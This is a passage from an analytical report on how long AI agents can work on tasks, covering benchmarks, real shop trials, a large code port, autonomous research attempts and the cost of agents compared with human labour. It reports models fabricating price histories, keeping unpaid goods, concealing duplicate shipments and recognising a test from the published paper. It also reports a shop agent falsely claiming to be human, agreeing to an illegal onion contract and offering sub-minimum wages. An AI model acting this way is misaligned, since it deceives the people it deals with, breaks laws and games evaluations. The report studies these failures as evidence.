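Both studies cover short customer-service conversations, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to coding or research. They still recommend simulation for broad comparisons, followed by a smaller set of tasks with real people. Developers could train agents the same way, mostly in simulation with regular checks against people. That would cost far less than using people throughout, but the checks would take as long as the real events.

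Simulated workplaces are becoming more detailed. According to *WorkWorlds* (2026), two earlier ones contained only the systems and data their tasks needed, with no history of past operations and no employees who see things differently. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a generator that creates an organisation's employment histories, projects and messages before an agent starts work. The agent sees its colleagues' requests and has to work out from the evidence what needs doing.

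Results from one changing workplace suggest slower progress than in coding. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested agents on 50 scenarios of two to six tasks each. GPT-4o succeeded 13% of the time, GPT-5.1 23% and Gemini-3-Flash 35%. On METR's original tasks, the horizon of GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1, was about 15 times that of GPT-4o. On the logistic curve used above, a gain of that size would raise a 13% success rate to about 60%, rather than 23%. But GPT-5.1 may have scored low because it did too little, not because it lacked ability, since it made 62 tool calls on average and Gemini-3-Flash made 232. The comparison is also old and involves few models.

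### How waiting limits speed

Suppose a project takes a person 160 hours, of which 100 are work and 60 are spent waiting for other people. A faster agent shortens only the work:

| Agent's speed compared with a person | Work | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 hours | 60 hours | 160 hours |
| 2 times | 50 hours | 60 hours | 110 hours |
| 10 times | 10 hours | 60 hours | 70 hours |
| 100 times | 1 hour | 60 hours | 61 hours |

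If an agent works ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 2.3 times as fast. Another tenfold speedup saves just nine more hours.

Waiting delays the end of the project, but it makes the task harder for the agent only when the reply changes what the agent has to do. The time horizon measures human work, so a slow supplier doesn't mean the agent needs a longer horizon. The project counts as 100 hours if the evaluator leaves out the waits, because a person would do something else during them, and as 160 if the evaluator includes them. That choice alone shifts the measured horizon by two-thirds of a doubling.

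Waiting could still slow the growth of horizons indirectly, by slowing AI research. If a training run takes weeks, agents that write code faster don't shorten it. The next generation of agents then arrives later than it would if all of the research sped up as much as the coding.

### Work that suits agents

Many valuable long tasks involve few other people. Translating a large program into another language, making it run faster or searching for a proof can take a person months, and nearly everything an agent needs for this work is already on the computer. Speed also helps with changing requirements, because an agent that finishes 100 hours of work in ten hours leaves the client less time to change their mind and can show them a working version the next day.

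Organisations can also arrange other projects to suit agents. They can write down decisions, name one person to answer an agent's questions, and let the agent work on something else while it waits. Even a small change can help. Li and colleagues found that giving agents the SlackBench messages as ordinary files, instead of through the chat service's tools, raised their success rate by about 8 percentage points on average and cut the cost of running Opus 5.5 by 54%.

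Agents might coordinate better than human teams. The essay *i underestimated ai capabilities again* argues that they are cheap and patient enough to do far more task-tracking and documentation than people do. A colleague of its author therefore proposes judging a project's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time one person would need. The two times have been similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours. But if a project takes one person 1,000 hours and a team 200, and the team's time is the better guide, agents will be able to do it 2.3 doublings sooner than you would expect from the one-person time.

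Epoch AI notes that automation has historically required a lot of reorganisation of work. The time this takes may delay the use of agents by years without slowing the growth of their time horizons.

The optimistic reply is strongest for digital projects with a stable goal and few outside decisions, where there is little reason to expect other people to slow growth. For research and office projects whose participants answer questions and record their decisions, the messiness results support a lag of perhaps one to two years behind the coding trend. The case for a lasting slowdown is strongest for negotiation, sales, management and laboratory work, where an agent must influence people or wait for events that simulators reproduce badly. No trend line exists for these kinds of work, although trials in which agents run shops and businesses have begun to provide direct evidence.

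## Reading the results of agents left to run for days or weeks

An agent that runs a shop or rewrites a large program faces most of the suspected obstacles to long tasks at once. Such trials are more realistic than benchmarks but harder to interpret. In 2026, agents translated half a million lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, while another agent's mistake in the staff rota closed a shop for several days.

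### What to look for in a long run

Who chose the task and how much people helped the agent matter equally in reading these results. A company demonstrating its own product will pick work the product does well. If an engineer corrects an agent every evening, a two-week run is closer to a series of one-day runs.

Unreported failures can make a rare success look typical. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

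The best check comes from someone who did not build the agent and knows the subject well enough to reject the result. Conference reviewers are outsiders, but their decisions are inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same set of papers, and the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

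### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents, built an early trial of this kind called *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). It gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and instruct a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week. Each decision was easy, but the agent had to keep making sensible decisions for months of simulated time.

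Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, while the one person who tried the task reached $844. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing and ended with $476. The person's single result beat the worst run of every model.

Many breakdowns began when the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. A person could have waited until they came later that day. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. In another, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect.

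Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents failed because their memory was full. In the main experiments, the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens, plus any notes it looked up. Sonnet stopped making sales on day 102 on average, 51 days after its 30,000-token window had filled, and two other models stopped before theirs was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

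This counts against the idea that agents break down simply because the text they are working with keeps growing. It doesn't rule out memory problems, because a full memory keeps dropping older text, and an agent that failed on day 102 may have lost something it needed. Nine models are also too few to measure the correlation well, and its true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75.

All these models are long out of date, and Andon Labs has replaced the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the new version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and the company's post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) give these results from September 2026, rounded here to the nearest $100:

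| Model | Average balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| A strong human strategy (Andon Labs' estimate) | about $63,000 |

Total collapse seems to have become rare among the best models. The error ranges for the top five on the leaderboard were between 7% and 19% of the average. If one of a model's five runs had ended at zero, even the standard error would have been at least 25%. The models now fall short mostly in business skill. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong strategy could earn, although nobody has shown that a person would earn that much.

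The score also depends on how a model treats its suppliers. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up price histories when negotiating, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A model can also lose money by being too suspicious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relaying a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. The model recognised the test, recalled details from the published paper and mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A newer model's lower balance, such as Opus 5.5's compared with Opus 5's, is therefore weak evidence that progress on long tasks has slowed.

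### Anthropic's office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the products, set the prices and talked over Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees and could argue with it. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop run by its AI agent lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. Customers talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all customers were getting the staff discount, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it began offering them again within days. For two days it claimed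 to be a person and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer.

The shop did much better later in 2025. In its second report, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic says that weeks with losses had largely disappeared. By then the company was running the shop with Claude Sonnet 4, and later 4.5, and had given the agent a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It also required the agent to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes.

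Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. An agent that designed merchandise was more successful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

The shop was still easy to exploit. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, but an employee stopped them. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire a guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run a version of the shop. Futurism writes that the agent bought a PlayStation, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's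 AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic also says its employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the agent had easier customers. The trial shows that an agent with good procedures can make a profit from people who deal with it honestly, but it still needed human help with people who were dishonest.

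### A shop on a San Francisco street

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a public shop managed by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders gave the agent $100,000, a credit card and premises on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The agent planned the shop and hired two employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) notes that people signed the lease and helped with permits. The agent failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but persuaded one employee to come in at the last minute.

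By May, mistakes in the staff schedule had closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. The agent had also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff and then put them on sale. bzh.life, a Ukrainian site citing Bloomberg, put the early losses at about $13,000. In August, the agent decided to fire an employee. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, considers the shop little more than marketing for Andon Labs. In September, Slashdot relayed a report from the news site SFGATE, which had visited the shop and found that it had no customers and was losing money fast.

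Andon Labs had more encouraging results with a café in Stockholm that it handed to another agent. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong trade after two weeks. But a new café may attract curious visitors at first, and a boutique with a high rent may fail under any manager. The founders did not expect Andon Market to make much money. Without similar businesses run by people for comparison, the profits and losses are weak evidence about the agents. The rota mistakes are better evidence, because a competent manager would avoid them in any location.

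### Moving Bun to another language

The most impressive success is in software. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript applications, and its co-founder Jarred Sumner now works at Anthropic. In 2026 he used Claude to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, and produced over a million lines of Rust. *The Rustification of Bun* reports Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand.

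The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main stages of the rewrite. Sumner first split the work among four groups of 16 agents, each group with its own copy of the code. The agents translated the program in about two days, and each change got two critical reviews before they saved it. Nothing compiled at first, and Claude then worked through about 1,600 compiler errors, one part of the program at a time, in about 12 hours.

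The agents had unusually good feedback. Bun's existing test suite had a million checks and did not depend on the programming language, so the agents could run it on the new version. They also had a working original to copy. Sumner, quoted by the developer Willison (2026), said he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading their output for bugs and having Claude change the process when something went wrong.

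Suppose he worked on this ten hours a day, and the small team in his estimate would have had three engineers. He would then have put in 110 hours to save about 6,000. That would be a huge gain in productivity, but it would not give Claude a 6,000-hour time horizon, because METR's measure counts only work an agent completes without such help.

Sumner had an interest in the result, though he started the port as an experiment and did not expect it to work. The outside evidence is partial. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed copy of Claude Code and concluded that the new version of Bun was running on millions of devices. This confirms that Anthropic trusted the code enough to release it, but it is not an independent review of the code's quality.

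Anthropic reports that its developers also migrated ten packages in a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The success rate is probably above 74% if those were the only ten attempts, but it was 33% if the developers abandoned another 20.

Kirgis and colleagues mention a smaller, earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own. They ran the experiment to find out what the agent could do. An app is easier to specify than a shop or a research programme, but the researchers did not work for the model's developer, so the result does not depend on a company's account of its own product.

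### Two research papers that their authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues then gave agents a much less well-defined job. The agents worked on the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed. The agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

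Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and further credit for GPU experiments. The researchers gave no advice about either question, but they fixed a bug in the harness, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing. They also released their records of the work, except for material on the paper that was still secret, and disclosed their pilot runs.

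The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions went far beyond the evidence.

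The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the original authors had tried first, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Neither agent changed its overall approach after the first day, and both left over half of their model budget unspent.

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft never recommended accepting it and raised many of the same objections as the authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not start again. Similarly, in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents mostly did nothing about evidence of their own errors.

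A different model and harness did not solve the problem. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It found better data than the Claude agent had, but its experiments were also too small to support its conclusions. The AI Village, a public trial of AI agents, also reported that poor choice of data was a main failure when its agents tried open-ended research.

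The original authors who graded the agents' papers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents had far less time than the original authors, but they left so much of their budget unused that another week would probably not have helped. The bigger limitation is that the agents were tested on only two questions. An agent with a 50% chance of writing an acceptable paper on each question would fail on both a quarter of the time.

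### Whether checks and stable goals explain the results

Two features seem to separate the successes from the failures. One is a fast check that shows whether the work so far is correct. The other is a goal that stays the same, so that the agent needn't decide halfway through what would count as a good result. Sorting the cases this way gives:

| Case | Human work involved | Fast check | Stable goal | Result |
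|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | A year for a small team | Yes | Yes | In use |
| iPhone app | Unknown | Mostly | Yes | Released |
| Engineering for the two papers | Part of a project lasting months | Yes | Yes | Completed |
| Research for the two papers | Months | No | No | Rejected |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Perhaps 27 hours | Partly | Yes | Profitable, but far below the estimated potential |
| Anthropic's shop, late 2025 | Continuing | Partly | Partly | Mostly profitable, with human support |
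| Andon Market | Continuing | Partly | Partly | Losing money |

The person who tried the original Vending-Bench got through 67 simulated days in five hours. At that pace, a simulated year takes 27 hours, or a little over three working days, which is the figure used here for Vending-Bench 2. The new version may be slower to play.

Length alone does not explain which projects succeeded. The Bun port succeeded, though it would have taken people more work than any other project whose length is known, while the agent at Andon Market failed at drawing up a rota, which takes a manager minutes. Length still matters, because success falls as tasks get longer on METR's tasks, which are much more alike than these cases. A reasonable reading is that checks and stable goals determine which kinds of work agents can do, while length affects how often they succeed within each kind.

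The agents in the research trial got quick feedback from the AI reviewer, which kept rejecting their drafts, but it did not help them. When a reviewer says that the evidence is too weak, the agent still has to invent a better experiment, whereas a compiler error shows which line of code to repair. A check probably has to show the agent what to do next, as well as detect failure, to keep a long run on course.

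Other explanations fit the same cases. Every clear success was in software engineering, which developers have trained models to do most intensively. The largest success also had an expert watching for most of the run, whereas the researchers avoided guiding the agents on their questions. Sorting the cases also takes judgment, since one could say that a shop's goal, profit, stays the same even when the products and prices needed to earn it change.

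With so few cases, an explanation can also fit by luck. A feature assigned to seven cases by coin toss would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching all seven yes-or-no outcomes. Someone who considered 20 such features would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one that matched. The cases aren't independent either, since two come from the same pair of experiments. A demonstration like the Bun port proves that a result is possible with a certain amount of help, but it can't provide the success rate needed to calculate a time horizon.

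Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one feature of the same project at a time. They could have agents port medium-sized programs with the tests either available throughout or hidden until the end. In a second experiment, they could change the requirements halfway through. If agents completed 70% of the ports with the tests available and 40% with them hidden, the difference would be two standard errors with about 20 projects of each kind. Repeating the test comparison with programs of different sizes would show whether hiding the tests matters more as projects get longer, as expected from the argument about weak feedback.

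## Comparing the cost of long agent runs with human labour

An agent that can finish a month of work may still cost more than the person it would replace. If the cost of a run grows faster than the length of the task, agents will be able to do month-long projects well before anyone can afford to use them that way. Growth should then slow first in the length of the tasks people give to agents. METR's chart might show this slowdown late or not at all, because it takes little account of cost.

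### What makes a long run expensive

Providers charge by the token, at one rate for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. A long-running agent reads far more than it writes, because the harness sends it the history of the run again at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to that history. The second step rereads 1,000 tokens, the third rereads 2,000, and over N steps the total is

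1,000 · (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = 500 · N · (N − 1)

Doubling the number of steps therefore makes rereading about four times as expensive. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, the bill would be:

| Steps | Tokens reread | Cost | Cost with a 90% discount | Cost with a fresh start every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| 200 | 20 million | $40 | $4 | $20 |
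| 400 | 80 million | $160 | $16 | $40 |
| 1,000 | 500 million | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |

The fourth column applies a discount for prompt caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the model reads it again. This makes every run cheaper, but the cost still rises with the square of the number of steps. In the last column, the harness restarts the model with short notes, so the cost rises only in proportion to the number of steps, ignoring the notes themselves. Restarting also loses information, as described earlier. Extending the squared growth to a month-long project would greatly overestimate its cost, because no harness rereads a month of history at every step.

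Li and colleagues found that an average run on the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench used 9.8 million tokens over 239 steps. That is about 41,000 tokens per step, most of which must have been rereading. But token counts alone are a poor guide to price. MiniMax M3 used nearly five times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost less than a third as much.

Running several attempts in parallel multiplies the cost, and using a second model to check the work adds to it. The agent may also run expensive computations. When METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its harness was inefficient, but cheaper tokens would have saved little on those runs.

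### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord asks whether agents are getting more expensive relative to people. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, however long the attempt takes. Horizons and total costs could both triple every year without changing this figure.

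METR could not just give Ord the cost of its tests. It runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so its total spending is a poor guide to how much was necessary. Ord instead used a chart published with METR's GPT-5 results, which shows how each agent's horizon grows as it spends more on a task. He drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart and looked for two points on each agent's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. The "saturation point" is where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only about 1%.

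Agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3) at their sweet spots, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total rose from about $10 to $240 for a task 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour.

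Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that METR's trend depends partly on spending that can't keep growing, and that practical use will fall further and further behind the trend.

The evidence that each generation of models costs more per hour is weaker than the evidence that pushing a single model to its limit is expensive. Ord compared a handful of models and did not plot their costs against release dates. The models whose costs came close to human wages were all from OpenAI, and METR's page suggested that their prices were estimates based on an older model. Ord suspected that the true costs might be several times lower.

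### Bigger tasks and bigger shares of human cost

An agent run can cost more simply because the task is larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes measuring an agent's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If human labour costs $100 an hour, an agent that does one-hour tasks for $5 each and a successor that does eight-hour tasks for $40 each both cost 5% as much as a person, and developers could repeat the improvement many times. If the successor instead costs $400 per task, the fraction rises to 50%, and another such increase would make the next agent far more expensive than a person.

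According to the essay, doubling the money spent on an agent should at first double the length of the tasks it can complete, much as it does for people. Returns then level off, though better models reach that point at longer tasks. In some fields where work is easy to check, eight times the computation might still double the horizon after returns start to fall. Because a human also costs twice as much for a task twice as long, each such doubling would quadruple the agent's cost relative to a human's. An agent that started at 5% of human cost could therefore double its horizon twice, reaching 20% and then 80%, before a third doubling made it more expensive than a human.

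The essay's charts use invented data, and it offers only as a suspicion the claim that progress in 2025 came mostly from the repeatable kind. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of METR's test runs doubles faster than the time horizon. To do this, METR would first have to work out where each model stopped improving, because of Ord's point about wasted spending.

METR has since used the same experiment on training speed to measure when an agent's returns fall too low to compete with people. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to a public contest based on the same task, and estimated from the interviews that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed.

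The six agents had expenditure horizons between zero and about $3,000, which would pay for 20 hours of human work. A more efficient harness would make the runs cheaper, but METR doubts that it would change the horizons dramatically or let the agents find larger gains. Agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, in which case a second run after a successful first one would have few left to find. These results are good evidence that cost can stop an agent from competing on longer work, but they cover only one heavily optimised problem. The Decoder notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

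Rising costs might also matter less if long tasks are disproportionately valuable. *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questions the assumption that a task twice as long is worth twice as much. But even though a finished product can be worth more than the wages of the people who made it, a company that could hire people to do the same work has little reason to pay much more for an agent than they would charge, unless the agent finishes sooner or does the work better.

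### What OpenAI's researchers spend

The largest published costs for agent work come from OpenAI. It says that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, at the prices it charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In mid-August, OpenAI (2026) had put these figures at more than $600 and $7,000.

Over 21 working days, the October figures come to $50,400 for the median researcher's agents and $483,000 for the heaviest users' agents. A month of human work costs $16,700 at the illustrative rate of $100 an hour, so the agents cost three times as much as a person in the median case and about 29 times as much for the heaviest users.

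This doesn't show that agents cost more than people for the same work, because each researcher directs many of them. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* states that each researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour days per day. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over 10% had at least 16. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 eight-hour days gives roughly $53 per hour of running time. This estimate is rough because $2,400 is a median and 5.7 is probably an average.

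An hour of running time also isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the count includes agents started by other agents, and that three agent-days don't mean three days of completed research. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, an hour of running time at $53 pays for five hours of attempted human work, or about $11 an hour. If half of that work is useless, each useful hour costs about $21.

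OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. For a team of ten, that makes the agents worth about four colleagues. At the median rate, the team's agents would cost $504,000 a month at list prices, so they would be worth the price only if each colleague cost at least $126,000 a month. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models, and its researchers probably cost far more than $100 an hour, so the spending may make sense for OpenAI. An employer who pays list prices and ordinary wages would need to get much more out of each agent to justify the cost.

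### What a finished task costs

A buyer who wants to compare an agent with a person needs the price of a completed task. The simplest estimate divides the average price of a run by the success rate, which spreads the cost of the failures over the successes. The results from Li and colleagues show how much this can change the ranking:

| Model | Average cost of a run | Tasks solved, out of 46 | Cost per solved task |
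|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | $3.60 | 1 | $166 |
| MiniMax M3 | $6.13 | 3 | $94 |
| Grok 4.5 | $10.95 | 13 | $39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $21.14 | 7 | $139 |
| GPT-5.4 | about $26 | 1 | about $1,200 |

Hy3 had the cheapest runs but cost over four times as much per solved task as Grok 4.5. Estimates based on a single solved task are very uncertain. The models solved mostly the easier tasks and may fail the others however often they try, so a buyer can't assume that $39 is enough to get any given task on the list done.

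Someone also has to find out whether a run succeeded. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If r is the price of a run, v the price of reviewing it and p the success rate, the expected cost of repeating the task until it succeeds is

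cost of a finished task = (r + v) / p

Suppose a month-long run costs $2,000 and a reviewer needs 16 hours at $100 an hour, so each attempt costs $3,600. At a 50% success rate, a finished project costs $7,200 on average, less than half the human price of $16,700. At 10%, it costs $36,000. The break-even success rate is $3,600 divided by $16,700, or about 22%. This rate is the same if the buyer tries the agent once and hires a person if it fails, since the attempt costs $3,600 either way and saves $16,700 only if it succeeds.

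In this example, even if computation were free, the break-even rate would fall only to about 10%, because the reviewer would still cost $1,600. A program that can check the result lowers the rate much further. Cost should therefore limit agents least on work that a program can check, where the other obstacles are also weakest.

Longer horizons reduce the cost of a finished task even if prices don't change. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation of when agents pay for themselves, found that only reliability mattered much. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon needs 16 attempts on average to complete a 160-hour project, but only four once its horizon reaches 80 hours. On the Weibull curve with k at 0.6, the same increase in horizon only reduces the average from about five attempts to three. These figures assume that attempts are independent.

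A low cost per run doesn't make an agent cheaper than human labour if the agent never completes the task. Kirgis and colleagues tested two research agents, each with a model budget of $3,000, which would pay for only 30 hours of human work at $100 an hour. Neither produced an acceptable paper, so the trial provides no estimate of what one would cost.

### How fast prices fall

Ord's comparison leaves out how prices change after a model's release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that all the models he compared were among the best available when they came out, and that developers soon find cheaper ways to reach the same performance. They train smaller models on the output of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better hardware.

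On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a job that cost $50,000 when an agent first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

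Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, report the same range for the cheapest models that reach a given benchmark score. They compared the cost of running whole benchmarks, so their figures account for newer models using more tokens. Costs fell almost half as fast when they included models that were not the best value. They also found that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall even as the top score rises and takes more expensive models to reach.

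*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. It combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to estimate the price of a token from a model of constant quality. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 59%, entirely because better models were released at similar prices. It did not fall from January to July 2026.

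Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest model that was good enough. It also tracks the price per token, so it misses any savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen at all. But the data for completed tasks apply token counts measured once, in mid-2026, to all earlier months, so they could easily miss a real decline. Zhu says the data can't be used to test Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

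The rate matters a great deal for how long a new ability stays unaffordable. If an agent's first completed month-long projects cost ten times as much as human labour, the wait until the prices match would be:

| Fall in price | Estimate | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | Upper end for Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues | 12 months |
| Fivefold a year | Lower end of the same range | 17 months |
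| 40% a year | Zhu, per token | 4.5 years |

The first two rows are the better guide for a buyer who can switch to the cheapest model that does the job. They may still be optimistic for long projects. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle, and there may be a size below which a model can't be a good general agent. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI also expects a shortage of computing capacity, particularly for agents that work with long histories. This would raise the price of the best models, though it expects cheaper ones to keep catching up quickly.

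### Later use or slower growth

If every new task length starts at ten times the human cost and takes 17 months to become affordable, the affordable horizon stays 17 months behind the frontier and doubles just as often. It grows more slowly only if new abilities become more expensive relative to people with each generation, as Ord suspects they do. If the frontier horizon doubled every four months and its initial hourly cost doubled every year, the affordable horizon would double every 5.7 months with prices falling fivefold a year, or every 9.4 months with prices falling by 40% a year.

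Neither case would lower the horizon on METR's chart, since METR spends whatever it takes to reach a model's best performance. Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement on longer and presumably costlier tasks. High running costs should lower a forecast of how many people agents will replace, but not a forecast of what agents can do.

Cost can lower the measured horizon if it limits training. At $2,000 each, 100,000 month-long rollouts would cost $200 million, and the same number of year-long rollouts, at 12 times the price, would cost $2.4 billion. Developers pay less than list prices, and better hardware and shorter reasoning also reduce their costs. But they can't save money as customers can by waiting for a small model that matches last year's best one, because a new frontier model has to generate its own training rollouts.

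Under the assumptions used earlier for RL, a training budget that quadruples every year allows the horizon to double every six months. If rollouts of a given length also became 40% cheaper each year, the horizon could double every 4.4 months. Cost would then slow growth only slightly, as long as training budgets kept quadrupling. With a flat budget, the same fall in price would allow one doubling every 16 months.

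## Turning the arguments into a forecast

Some obstacles to longer tasks require extra doublings before agents can do a project of a given length, while others make each doubling take longer. An extra doubling delays near and distant targets about equally if the pace is steady, but a longer doubling time delays distant targets more. A forecaster therefore needs to decide which effect each obstacle has before estimating dates.

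### Choosing the task, the success rate and the starting point

A forecast has to be about a specific kind of work, because an agent's time horizon on well-defined software tasks is weak evidence of how long it could run a shop. The example here is a forecast of the time horizon at a 50% success rate on software projects with a clear goal that a program can check.

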